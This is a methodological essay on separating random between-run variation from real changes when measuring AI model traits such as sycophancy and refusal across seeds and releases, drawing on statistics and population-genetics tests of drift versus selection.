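For pretraining, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied ten replicates at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was broadly stable across seeds, but individual answers varied much more. Agreement between replicates on multiple-choice questions settled at a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

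Fine-tuning can have a similar effect. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned an older language model with five seeds. On a small test of causal reasoning, the replicates averaged 73% correct but agreed with one another on only 68% of answers, compared with about 61% if their mistakes had been unrelated. Two replicates can therefore have the same trait score but show the trait on different prompts.

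Measures of gender bias varied widely across the PolyPythias seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this reflects poor tests, with too few or badly written items, more than real differences in bias. Researchers can check this easily by splitting the prompts into two random halves and scoring every replicate on each. If the replicates that score high on one half also score high on the other, they differ on the trait. If not, the test is mostly measuring noise, and adding replicates won't fix it.

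Two of the 50 PolyPythias runs were clear outliers, and only those two had a sudden jump in loss during training. The Greek model's scores, two near 76 and one near 69, also look more like an occasional failure than even scatter. In *The FID Lottery*, changing only the data order gave mostly near-identical results and a few bad ones. A standard deviation describes such patterns poorly because it is too large for the ordinary runs and too small for the failures. It makes sense to report every replicate's score as well as the spread.

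A developer should keep a failed replicate only if it would have kept such a run in normal training. If it throws away any run with a jump in its loss, it should throw away replicates with the same problem, since such a run would never have become a release. It should make that decision before looking at the trait scores, to avoid discarding runs because their scores are inconvenient.

### Dividing the spread between pretraining and post-training

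A full replicate repeats both pretraining and post-training, so its score combines luck from the two:

> score = recipe average + pretraining luck + post-training luck + sampling error

To separate the variation caused by pretraining from that caused by post-training, researchers pretrain several base models from the same recipe and post-train each of them with several seeds. Differences between models that share a base come from post-training. Researchers must correct the differences between bases before attributing them to pretraining.

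Suppose there are three base models, each with two post-training seeds, and the trait scores are 10 and 14, 16 and 20, and 13 and 17. Within each pair the variance is 8, so the post-training variance is 8. (This includes sampling error, which the researchers would subtract as before.) The averages of the pairs are 12, 18 and 15, and their variance is 9. It is tempting to call this the pretraining variance and to conclude that pretraining matters slightly more. But each average covers only two models, so it still contains half of the post-training variance:

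> pretraining variance = 9 − 8/2 = 5

Post-training luck therefore matters more in this example. The total variance is 13, which gives a between-run spread of 3.6 points.

*Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021) warns of this upward bias. In its older and smaller models, the variance of individual answers due to fine-tuning was two to eight times the variance due to pretraining. Pretraining can also account for more of the variance than later training does. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 small models. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in how often the models failed to refuse, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%, all with wide margins of error. Because the split can differ this much, a developer can't safely assume that figures from someone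 else's models apply to their own.

Nesting also guards against the simpler mistake of pooling replicates of different models. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports how several traits changed under further training, using five models with five seeds each. Under one training method, sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree) rose by 4.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 12.0. That standard deviation includes differences between models as well as between seeds, so it doesn't measure the spread between runs of the same model, which could be much smaller.

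### When retraining is too costly

Few developers will repeat the pretraining of a large model just to estimate a standard deviation. Other methods need less compute, but each captures only part of the variation between runs.

#### Reseeding only the post-training

The developer can keep one base model and repeat everything after pretraining with new seeds. This measures the random variation from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not from pretraining. With the made-up scores above, it would give a spread of 2.8 points instead of 3.6.

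If the older and newer models share a base, most of the random variation from pretraining affects both and cancels out when they are compared, so repeating the post-training with different seeds gives a nearly correct estimate of how much they could differ by chance. If the newer model has a new base, variation from pretraining can account for part of the difference, and the developer has no estimate of how much.

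Using a shared base doesn't remove the problem entirely, because different bases can react differently to the same post-training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes an experiment that split one pretraining run of a one-billion-parameter model into branches, gave each branch different data for the last stretch, and then put them all through identical post-training. The branches lost different amounts of their tendency to refuse. The researchers chose the data differences, so the experiment doesn't measure how much runs differ by chance, but it suggests that a result from one base may not hold for another, however many post-training seeds the developer tries.

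A developer can measure a little of the random variation from pretraining by repeating only the end of it. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports three versions of the last tenth of a run, each on different data, for a model with 1.6 billion parameters. The standard deviation across versions was 0.1 points for the average of ten ability tests, but as high as 0.9 for single tests, and a trait score is more like a single test. The spread between full pretraining runs is probably larger, because these three versions shared their starting weights and the first nine tenths of their training.

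#### Training smaller replicas

Another option is to run the whole recipe many times at a small scale. This captures every source of randomness but misses anything that changes with scale, and the evidence on what changes is mixed.

Some evidence suggests that larger models vary less. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the word predictions of PolyPythias replicates. Late in training, replicates of the larger models slowly grew more alike, while those of the smallest never did. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code with reinforcement learning. Across three seeds, the standard deviation of their success rates was about 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion parameters and at most 0.5 at 32 billion.

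Other results point the opposite way. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* found that fine-tuning variance grew with model size. Both PolyPythias outliers were among the largest models in the set. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), models with 1.3 billion parameters still varied greatly in accuracy on many tests across eight seeds, even when only the starting weights changed. The Greek model, whose scores ranged over 7.7 points, is larger than any of these, although it uses only about 4 billion of its parameters for each word.

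None of these studies replicated a frontier model, so they don't show whether the spread among small models carries over to one. Most of them also measured ability or prediction, not dispositions. A small model may lack the trait altogether, in which case all its replicates will score close to zero and the spread will be misleadingly small. A developer that uses small replicas should train them at two or three sizes and check whether the spread of the trait score grows or shrinks with size. A steady trend would justify a cautious guess about the large model, but results from a single small size would be almost no basis for one.

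#### Using neighbouring checkpoints

The substitute that takes the least compute uses checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers routinely save during training. Without any extra training, developers can score the last several checkpoints on the trait and use the spread of those scores as a stand-in for the spread between runs.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with 20 pretraining runs of a one-billion-parameter model. Ten runs varied the starting weights and ten varied the data order. Across 30 ability benchmarks, the scatter of the final checkpoints correlated closely with the spread between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation.

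This result means that benchmarks whose scores vary a lot between checkpoints also tend to vary a lot between runs, though not necessarily by the same amount. To estimate the variation between runs of a large model, a developer would have to measure the ratio between the two on models it can afford to replicate, then assume that the ratio holds for the large one. The evidence also comes from ability tests at one small model size during pretraining, so we can only guess whether it applies to flattery or refusal after reinforcement learning.

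The number of checkpoints also matters, and Heineman and colleagues put the minimum at nine. Even if nine checkpoints gave fully independent scores, the true scatter could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.9 times the estimate. In practice, the scores are less independent because each checkpoint starts from the weights of the one before.

More seriously, neighbouring checkpoints share their starting weights and nearly all of their training. If chance makes a run unusual early on, its last checkpoints will all be unusual in the same way. The late checkpoints of the Greek run that scored 68.7 might well have clustered tightly around 69, even though two other seeds reached 76. Checkpoint scatter is therefore best treated as a rough lower bound on the variation between runs. Chance can easily explain a gap between two releases that is no larger than the scatter. It may also explain a gap several times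 larger, but only replicates can show whether it does.

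## Comparing two models without being misled by chance

In the earlier example, the rate of agreeing with users' mistaken claims rose from 12% in one model to 18% in the other, on the same test and with 2,000 independent answers from each. Whether chance could have produced this gap depends on which sources of chance the calculation includes.

### One gap, two standard errors

The usual test counts only sampling error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the formulas for language models. A score p from n independent answers has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.73 points for the older model and 0.86 for the newer one. The standard error of the gap combines the two:

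> √(0.73² + 0.86²) = 1.1 points

Dividing the gap by its standard error gives z, which here is about 5.3. Researchers conventionally call a gap statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Sampling error alone would produce a z that far from zero about one time in twenty, and a z of 5.3 less than once in a million.

Now suppose that replicates of each recipe have a between-run spread of 4 points, which is well within the range that seed studies have found. Each model is then a single draw from its recipe, and both draws add to the uncertainty:

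> √(1.1² + 4² + 4²) = 5.8 points

With this standard error, z is about 1.0. If the two recipes gave identical scores on average, chance would still produce a gap of six points or more about three times in ten.

Both calculations are correct, but they test different things. The z of 5.3 shows that these two models differ, which is all a customer choosing between them needs to know. The z of 1.0 is the relevant result for someone looking for a cause or predicting the next model, and it means there is little evidence that the newer recipe tends to produce more agreeable models.

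Using the small standard error for the larger question leads to overconfidence. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) simulated comparisons between two equally good training methods. When runs varied a lot, 95% intervals that accounted only for variation among test items contained the true difference about 53% of the time. Averaging more runs did not raise this rate, because the intervals became narrower as the estimates became more accurate.

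### Why more prompts do not help

More answers reduce only the sampling error. With 200,000 answers from each model instead of 2,000, that error would fall from 1.1 points to 0.11, but the full standard error would still be 5.7 points, so the z would rise only from 1.04 to 1.06.

Analyzing the answers more carefully has the same limit. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question, because the same questions tend to be easy or hard for both. If their scores correlate at 0.5 across questions, the sampling error of the gap falls from 1.1 points to 0.8. That raises the z of 5.3 to 7.5 but leaves the z of 1.0 almost unchanged. Miller also recommends correcting for related questions, such as several about one passage. On one reading test, this correction tripled the standard error. Both methods give a more accurate sampling error, but neither can be used to estimate what another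 training run would have produced.

Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, give the example of a researcher who thinks that male mice have heavier brains than female mice. He could weigh the brains of five males and five females once each, or weigh one male's brain and one female's brain five times each. Both designs produce ten measurements, but the second provides almost no evidence about the sexes because it includes only one mouse of each. In a random sample of 200 animal studies, Lazic and colleagues found pseudoreplication in 46% and correct replication in only 22%.

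When researchers compare training recipes, each model is an experimental subject and each answer is a measurement of it. To learn more about a recipe, they must therefore repeat the training run, which is the unit of replication. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) follows this rule explicitly and treats the checkpoints saved during one run as repeated measurements of that run.

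### How many runs it takes

With R runs of each recipe, the uncertainty in the difference between their average scores is:

> variance of the difference = 2(σ² + v) / R

Here σ is the spread between runs, and v is the sampling variance of one run's score, averaged over the two recipes. In the example, σ² is 16 and v is about 0.6, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from differences between runs. Knopov and Shvai call σ² a floor that a larger test set cannot remove.

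The formula also gives the number of runs needed to detect a real difference of Δ points:

> R = 2(σ² + v)(1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it exists, at 80%. For a six-point difference, the formula gives 7.2, which rounds up to eight runs per recipe. Researchers must also estimate the spread from the same runs, so they need a t-test, which is slightly stricter. With that test, eight runs per recipe give a power of about 78% and nine give about 83%, so the comparison takes eight or nine runs per recipe.

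Smaller differences take many more runs to detect, because halving Δ quadruples R. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, makes the same calculation with a measured spread of about 5 points. Detecting a gain of five points takes 16 runs per recipe, detecting three points takes 44, and detecting two points, the size of many published gains, takes about 99.

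The estimated number of runs is very uncertain if the spread comes from a small pilot. If five replicates give an estimated spread of 4 points, the number needed could plausibly be anywhere from about five to nearly sixty. Knopov and Shvai found that planning with an upper bound on the pilot variance, instead of the estimate itself, makes a study much less likely to be too small.

If a developer has only one run of the new recipe, replicating the old recipe can't remove the chance variation in the new model's result. With a spread of 4 points between runs, the standard error of the gap stays above 4 points no matter how many times the old recipe is replicated, so z can't exceed 1.5 for a six-point rise. A rise of that size in a single new model therefore can't be convincing evidence about its recipe.

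Several runs per recipe don't guarantee a reliable test either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs on a simulated running task that differed only in their seeds. Splitting them into two groups of five gave a "significant" difference with p = 0.0016, which should happen by chance about once in 600 tries. The test's assumptions probably failed. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018), a tutorial on choosing the number of runs, warns that such failures make error rates inaccurate.

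Scores don't always follow a bell curve, although people often assume they do. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), most runs of a recipe scored about 0.97, but about one in five failed, with several close to guessing. A trait could behave the same way. Suppose the old recipe produces a model that scores 10% four times in five and 20% once in five. Its average is 12% and its spread is 4 points, just as in the example above. A new model at 20% would then be unremarkable, but the old recipe would never produce one at 15%. A bell curve with the same average and spread would make 20% look unusual and 15% look ordinary.

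A z of 1.0 doesn't show that the recipes are equivalent. To show that, researchers have to choose in advance a margin too small to matter, then find that the confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin in either direction. With a spread of 4 points and a margin of 3 points either way, researchers need more than 30 runs per recipe according to Knopov and Shvai's formula, even if the true difference is zero. With two or three runs per recipe, they usually can't show either that the recipes differ or that they're equivalent.

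### Testing many traits and reporting the ones that moved

So far the researchers have tested one trait, chosen in advance. If they test twenty traits at the 5% level and none has really changed, an average of one will still appear to have changed, as *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out. If the traits are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

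The problem is far worse if the researchers also leave out the between-run spread. A standard error of 1.1 points makes any gap above 2.2 points look significant. With a spread of 4 points, chance alone produces a gap that large 70% of the time, so about 14 of the twenty traits would appear to have changed. These false alarms may also seem to fit together, since related traits tend to move together. A run that is warmer by chance may also score higher on praise, agreement and reassurance, which can look like three separate confirmations.

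In *Same Voice, Different Lab*, Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 on 144 traits. In each trial they offered a model two traits and told it to adopt one without saying which, and a judge model worked out the choice from the answer. They ranked the traits by how often each model preferred them and reported the largest changes in rank between the two models. "Patient" rose 62 places and "poetic" fell 95.

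With 144 traits, some large moves are inevitable. The two rankings correlate at 0.831, which corresponds to a typical move of about 24 places. If the moves roughly followed a bell curve, the largest of the 144 would be around 65 places, so the rise of "patient" is about as large as the biggest move we would expect. The fall of "poetic" is too large to explain this way, so it probably stands out from the general reshuffling. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the changes show which features OpenAI had prioritised. That may be true, but comparing one model from each recipe is weak evidence for it.

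The simplest remedy is to fix the traits, prompts, judge and threshold before seeing the results. If researchers can choose them afterwards, the real number of tests becomes much larger than the number they report. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* also recommends reporting every comparison, including the unfavourable ones.

Researchers who test several traits also need to correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold of 0.05 by that number, so with twenty traits each one needs a p-value below 0.0025. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict, and is designed so that, on average, no more than 5% of the accepted traits are false alarms. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.0025, the second with 0.005, the third with 0.0075 and so on. Every result up to the last one that passes is accepted. If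 the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05, one trait is accepted under Bonferroni and three under Benjamini–Hochberg.

Neither correction fixes a wrong standard error. If the standard error includes only sampling error, a six-point gap has a p-value of about one in ten million and would remain significant after any reasonable correction.

### Regression to the mean

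Researchers often choose a trait to study because its score looks extreme. Such a score is probably due in part to luck, so a fresh measurement will on average be less extreme. This is regression to the mean, which Francis Galton first described after noticing that tall parents tend to have children shorter than themselves. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that without a comparison group, people can easily mistake regression to the mean for the effect of a programme.

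Suppose again that twenty traits have a between-run spread of 4 points and that the new recipe changed none of them. The trait that rises most will go up by about 11 points on average. If the developer then trains both recipes again, the expected gap on that trait is zero.

If the recipe did change some traits, part of the gap will remain. When the real changes vary around zero with a standard deviation of τ, the expected real change is:

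> observed change × τ² / (τ² + SE²)

With τ at 3 points and a standard error of 5.8, an observed rise of six points should shrink to about 1.3 points in new runs. With nine runs per recipe, the standard error falls to 1.9 and the same rise should shrink to about 4.3 points.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the same effect on leaderboards, where the top model ranks first partly because it was lucky with the test questions. They estimate that the leading score of 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems, was 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 record-breaking improvements in 2025 were smaller than that. The researchers also ranked models on half of the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks, then scored them on the other half. The top model's original score was off by an average of 2.38 points.

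Researchers can split the prompts in the same way for traits, using one half to find the traits that moved and the other half to measure how far. But this removes only the effect of chance in the choice of prompts, because both halves test the same models. In the example with twenty unchanged traits, fresh prompts would reduce the apparent 11-point rise by less than half a point. The rest comes from chance in training, and only fresh training runs would remove it.

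Developers should therefore explore with existing models and confirm with new ones. A developer might measure twenty traits on its two latest models, pick the three that moved most, and test only those on new replicates with new prompts. With a Bonferroni correction, testing three traits instead of twenty also reduces the number of runs needed to detect a six-point difference from about 17 per recipe to about 12. The confirmation must exclude the two original models, because the developer used their results to choose the traits.

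### What an audit of four release lines found

Outsiders usually have only the released models. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, July 2026) audited four open lines of chat models: Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. It tested three generations of each on five benchmarks of truthfulness, fairness and safety, with 200 questions per benchmark and three ways of presenting each question, for a total of about 36,000 scored answers.

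Benchmark scores changed by an average of 8.0 points, up or down, from one generation to the next. Fan and colleagues built a null model to estimate how much scores would change from sampling error alone. For each line, benchmark and presentation, they pooled the three generations into a single rate of correct answers, then used that rate to simulate new scores for every generation 5,000 times. The simulated scores changed by 2.2 points on average, so the real changes were 3.6 times as large.

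The null model treats all the simulated answers as independent, although the models answered the same questions. Fan and colleagues therefore present the ratio as a measure of size, without a p-value. Even so, sampling error is a very poor explanation for changes this large. The audit's results support its main recommendation to test each new release instead of carrying over the previous model's score.

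The null model contains no replicate trainings, so the result doesn't show that the changes came from anything other than drift. Even if the recipes had not changed the scores at all, a between-run spread of about 7 points would have produced an average change of 8.0. A spread of 7 points is near the top of the range in studies of small models, but a spread of 4 would still produce an average change of about 5. Nearly half of the changes were decreases, as expected from drift, although recipe changes that push different traits in different directions would look the same.

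The largest changes are harder to attribute to drift. Gemma's score on BBQ, a fairness benchmark, rose from 30.3% to 65.0% between its second and third generations. Even with a spread of 7 points, chance would rarely produce a jump that large among 40 comparisons. But BBQ questions have three options, so the earlier score is about what guessing would give. The third-generation model may have been better at answering questions in this format, which would be a change in ability more than in fairness. Four changes of over 20 points, all on BBQ or the truthfulness benchmark, account for a third of the total movement. Mistral's scores changed by only 3.7 points on average.

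The developers changed their training data, fine-tuning and sometimes model size between generations. The audit can't separate the effects of these changes from one another or from chance, and Fan and colleagues don't claim to have found a cause.

### What an outsider can still do

Someone with only two released models can't measure how much either recipe varies between runs, but they can borrow an estimate from models whose developers published replicates. Chang and colleagues have released the weights of their safety-trained models, along with the judge's labels for each prompt. The refusal rate in those models has a standard deviation of 2.7 points between base models, 2.1 points between post-training seeds, and 0.15 points from repeated sampling.

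If flattery varied as much as refusal does in these models, the rise from 12% to 18% would have a z of about 1.9 if the two models shared a base and 1.2 if they didn't. Outsiders often can't tell whether two models share a base. Krishna and colleagues, for example, could say only that GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 very likely do. The figures for variation are also for refusal in models with a billion parameters, so flattery in a commercial model could vary by quite a different amount.

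A range is therefore more honest than a single figure. For a six-point gap with 2,000 answers from each model, the calculation gives:

| Assumed between-run spread | Standard error of the gap | z | How often chance gives a gap of six points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.8 points | 3.3 | about 1 time in 1,000 |
| 2 points | 3.0 points | 2.0 | 1 time in 20 |
| 4 points | 5.8 points | 1.0 | 3 times in 10 |
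| 6 points | 8.6 points | 0.7 | about half the time |

The gap is significant only if the spread between training runs is no more than about 2 points. Reporting this threshold lets readers judge the result using their own estimate of the spread, and lets anyone who later trains replicates check the conclusion.

Outsiders can also measure reference traits, which training had no reason to favour. Epidemiologists call the equivalent a negative control. To check a drug study for bias, they look for an apparent effect on an outcome that the drug can't cause. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) describes two requirements in the standard approach. The control must have no causal link to the exposure, and it must be open to the same biases as the outcome of interest. For language models, a good reference trait is therefore one that training didn't target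 but that varies between runs about as much as the trait in question.

With enough controls, researchers can build a null distribution from real data. One study that Bots and colleagues cite used 37 controls for one question and 67 for another. Suppose an outsider measures 30 reference traits on both models, and their scores rise by an average of 1 point, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A 6-point rise in flattery is then only one standard deviation above the average, so it doesn't stand out from the changes in the reference traits. If the standard deviation were 1.5 points, the same rise would be more than three standard deviations above the average, and chance would be a much weaker explanation.

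This method needs no replicates and uses the models in question. But it assumes that the reference traits are as variable as flattery, and seed studies have found large differences between traits of the same model. It is also hard to be sure that training didn't affect a reference trait. Making a model more formal, for example, may shift dozens of traits at once, which would widen the null distribution and could hide a real change in flattery. The outsider should choose the reference traits and decide what would count as an ordinary change before seeing the results.

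Even a rise that stands out from every reference trait could come from an unusual run in which only this trait moved. An outsider comparing two released models can reasonably report that the newer one agrees with mistaken claims more often, by between 3.8 and 8.2 points on this test, and that the gap could be chance if retraining typically moves the score by more than 2 points. They should leave open whether training favoured the trait.

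## Testing a trend over several releases

Two releases give only one difference, which may be due to chance. A longer series also shows whether a trait keeps moving in the same direction. Suppose a company's last five models agreed with users' mistaken claims in 10%, 14%, 17%, 23% and 28% of their answers on the same frozen test. Four rises in a row suggest selection, but drift can also produce them. Population geneticists face the same problem whenever a genetic variant becomes more common, and their tests are a good starting point.

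### How chance produces a trend

The standard null model in genetics is the Wright–Fisher model, which assumes a population of fixed size N in which each member of a new generation copies the variant of a randomly chosen member of the previous one. Nothing favours any variant, so a variant's expected share never changes. Its actual share changes at random, because some members happen to leave more copies than others and each generation starts from the shares in the previous one. *Population genetics* (2024) explains that one variant eventually takes over the whole population, even without selection.

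A variant's share drifts faster in a smaller population. In a population of size N, a share v typically changes by √(v(1 − v)/N) in one generation. At a share of 10%, that is 0.3 percentage points in a population of 10,000 and nearly 7 points in a population of 20. A rise from 10% to 28% in four generations by drift alone would be practically impossible in the larger population but unremarkable in the smaller one.

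Drift can even produce the curve that people associate with selection. Linguists have often taken an S-shaped rise, slow at first, then fast, then slow again, as evidence that speakers preferred the new form. Ahern, Newberry and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary forces in language change*, simulated a variant that rose by chance alone. The full series was jagged, but averaging it over longer periods produced a smooth S-shaped curve.

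### The frequency increment test

Researchers usually don't know the effective size of the population, so a large change could mean strong selection or strong drift. Feder, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin (2013), in *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series*, get around this by estimating the strength of chance from the irregularity of the series itself. Their frequency increment test first rescales each change:

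> Yᵢ = (vᵢ − vᵢ₋₁) / √(2vᵢ₋₁(1 − vᵢ₋₁)(tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁))

Here vᵢ is the share at time tᵢ. The division puts all the changes on one scale, because drift moves a share further when it starts near 50% and when more time passes. Under drift alone, the rescaled changes should scatter around zero with equal variance, roughly in a bell curve. The researchers then apply an ordinary t-test of whether the average change is zero:

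> t = Ȳ / (S / √L)

Ȳ is the average of the L rescaled changes, and S is their standard deviation. The population size affects only the variance, which the t-test estimates from the data, so you don't need to know the population size.

The trait scores of the five models can stand in for the shares, with each release counting as one unit of time. Compare them with a jagged series that has the same endpoints:

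| Scores | Average rescaled change | Standard deviation | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 17, 23, 28% | 0.088 | 0.022 | 8.2 | 0.004 |
| 10, 19, 15, 26, 28% | 0.098 | 0.142 | 1.4 | 0.26 |

Both series rise by 18 points, and the jagged one has the larger average change after rescaling. But the jagged series' changes vary so much that drift could easily have produced its rise. The changes in the steady series are so similar that drift is a poor explanation, at least if the test's assumptions hold.

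The test needs at least three time points, because the variance can't be estimated from a single change. It also assumes that each share is measured accurately. In simulations, Feder and colleagues found that with samples of 100 or fewer at each time point, the test became too conservative and missed real selection more often. This is a reason to collect at least a thousand answers from each model when scoring a trait.

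Selection is hard to detect when it is very weak, because random variation hides it, and when it is very strong, because the variant can take over between two measurements. For example, scores of 10%, 10%, 28%, 28% and 28% give a t of 1.0 and a p-value of 0.39. One jump in an otherwise flat series always gives a t of exactly 1, however large the jump. This is a serious limitation for AI models, because adding a new reward signal may well cause one jump rather than a steady climb, so a high p-value isn't evidence of drift.

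### What linguists learned from using it

Ahern and colleagues applied the test to the history of English, where the data series were short and noisy, much like those of AI releases. They studied 36 verbs with both a regular and an irregular past tense, such as "sneak" ("sneaked" and "snuck"), using about 704,000 examples from American texts published between 1810 and 2009. For each verb, they divided the texts into periods and calculated the share of regular forms in each period.

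They could reject drift at the 5% level for only six of the 36 verbs. Four were moving towards the irregular form ("dove", "woke", "lit" and "snuck") and two towards the regular one ("weaved" and "smelled"). With 36 tests, about two would reject drift by chance, so the six probably include one or two false positives. They could not reject drift for the changes from "burnt" to "burned" and "spilt" to "spilled", which other researchers had described as part of a general trend towards regular forms.

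Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, repeated the analysis with 13 different ways of dividing the texts into periods. The overall result stayed similar, with about three to seven verbs showing selection in most versions, but which verbs did so depended on how the periods were divided. "Sneak" showed selection in almost every version where the periods held similar numbers of examples, and in none where the periods were equally long. Only four verbs showed selection in most versions.

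The verb "burn" shows how the choice of periods can hide a change. In ten-year periods, the share of the regular form, "burned", rose from 36% to 62% and then 82% at the start of the series, which looks like strong selection. The original analysis used longer periods for the early decades, when there were fewer texts. Its first period included most of the rise, so its series started at 86%.

Anyone testing AI models must similarly decide which releases belong in the series. Suppose a researcher includes only the company's first, third and fifth models, which scored 10%, 17% and 28%. The t is then 8.8, slightly higher than before, but the p-value rises from 0.004 to 0.07 because only two changes remain. Another researcher might add minor updates and get a different answer again. The sensible rule is to fix the list of releases before seeing the scores, and to report how the result changes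 under other reasonable lists.

Later methods rely less on the bell-curve assumption, which real series often violate. Karsdorp, Manjavacas and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying evolutionary forces in language change using neural networks*, trained a neural network on simulated series to tell drift from selection. The network worked better across different numbers of periods, but it doesn't estimate how strong the selection was.

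Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues (2023) estimate the strength of selection directly in *Reliable detection and quantification of selective forces in language change*. They search for the population size N and selection strength s that make the observed series most probable under a Wright–Fisher model with selection. To get a p-value, they simulate 1,000 series with drift alone and count how many fit selection better than the real one does.

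In their model, s is the amount that selection adds to a variant's log-odds in each generation. The rise from 10% to 28% over four releases corresponds to an s of about 0.31 per release. If selection continued at that strength, the next model should score about 35%, whereas under drift the best guess would be 28% again. Writing these predictions down before the next release is useful, although one new score will rarely be enough to tell selection from drift.

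With this method, Guerrero Montero and colleagues found fairly consistent evidence of selection for ten of the 36 verbs, including "burn" and "spill". They also tested whether the method could date a change in selection, using five groups of Spanish words whose spelling the Royal Spanish Academy reformed in 1763, 1815 or 1881. The method was not given the dates, but it placed a change within 12 years of the reform in every case. In two groups, though, the old spelling was disappearing quickly before the reform. If a trait rises after a release in which the developer changed its reward, the developer should likewise check whether the rise began before that release.

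### Reference loci and reference traits

The frequency increment test assumes that the population size stays constant. When the size fluctuates, chance is stronger in some intervals than in others, and the test loses power. Nishino (2013) simulated severe fluctuations with few time points in *Detecting Selection Using Time-Series Data of Allele Frequencies* and found that the test rejected drift in about 1% or fewer of neutral series, instead of the intended 5%.

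Nishino's solution is to measure other places in the genome, called reference loci, that selection probably doesn't affect. All of them pass through the same population, so their changes show how strong chance was in each interval. For each interval, he divides the rescaled change at the locus of interest by the typical change at the reference loci:

> tᵢ = D₀ᵢ / √(average of Dₕᵢ² over the reference loci)

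Each D is a change in share divided by √(v(1 − v)), where v is the earlier share. D₀ᵢ is for the locus of interest, and Dₕᵢ is for reference locus h. Population size and elapsed time affect the numerator and denominator of tᵢ equally, so both cancel. Adding the tᵢ and dividing by √L gives one statistic for the whole series. With five to ten or more reference loci, this test detected selection more often than the original test, even when the population size was constant.

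For AI models, the counterpart is to measure reference traits on every release in the series. This could solve a problem that the original test handles badly, which is that the time between releases is a poor measure of how much a trait could have drifted by chance. A company might release one model after a month of extra fine-tuning and the next after a year of work and a new pretraining run. If the reference traits moved a lot at the second release, that would show that the release changed traits in general.

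Suppose ten reference traits typically had a D of 0.10 at each release, which is about 4 percentage points for a trait that starts at 20%. The steady series then has a p-value of about 0.03, and the jagged series about 0.02. The two results are now close because chance variation is no longer estimated from how smoothly a few scores change. If the reference traits had moved twice as much, neither series would stand out.

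The analogy with genetics is weaker than it looks, however. Genetic drift acts on every locus with the same strength because all the loci share one population, but replicates have shown that a model's traits vary by different amounts. The traits also tend to move together, so ten reference traits might provide only as much information as three or four independent ones. It therefore helps to choose reference traits that don't correlate strongly with one another.

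Nishino also considered selection on the reference loci. It makes the test more conservative, but the test loses little power as long as this selection is no more than half as strong as selection on the locus of interest. He recommends avoiding references with shares below about 10%. A model trait that appears in 1% of answers would likewise be a poor reference, because it has little room to fall.

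### Which null model fits AI releases

The Wright–Fisher model exactly describes the simplest text generators that Riis studied. If new output replaces only a tenth of the text in each generation, drift adds a hundredth of the variance it would add if all the text were replaced. No such proof exists for flattery or refusal in released models, so applying these tests to them relies on analogy.

The analogy works best when the developer starts each model from its predecessor's weights or trains it on its predecessor's outputs, because a drifting trait then follows a random walk. If the developer uses neither, the scores only scatter around an average, and the frequency increment test has the wrong null model.

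How strongly the jagged series suggests a push depends on how the models were trained. If each model was built on the one before, the evidence is weak. The frequency increment test gives a p-value of 0.26, because a random walk often ends far from where it began. If the models were trained afresh, a better test is to fit a straight line to the five scores and check whether its slope could be zero. The line rises by 4.3 points per release, with a p-value of 0.03, which is fairly good evidence of a push.

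The opposite mistake, taking a random walk for a trend, is probably more common. A straight-line test assumes that the random variation at each release is independent of the last, so it will produce too many false trends if the models do inherit from one another. For example, a researcher might pick out a trait because it has risen at four releases in a row. Under a random walk, this happens one time in 16, so we would expect to see it in at least one of twenty independent traits, whereas under scatter it happens only one time in 120.

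Outsiders often can't tell what a new model inherited, and many releases probably mix the two patterns, using a fresh base model but training data from older models. The cautious approach is to run both tests and claim a trend only if both reject chance.

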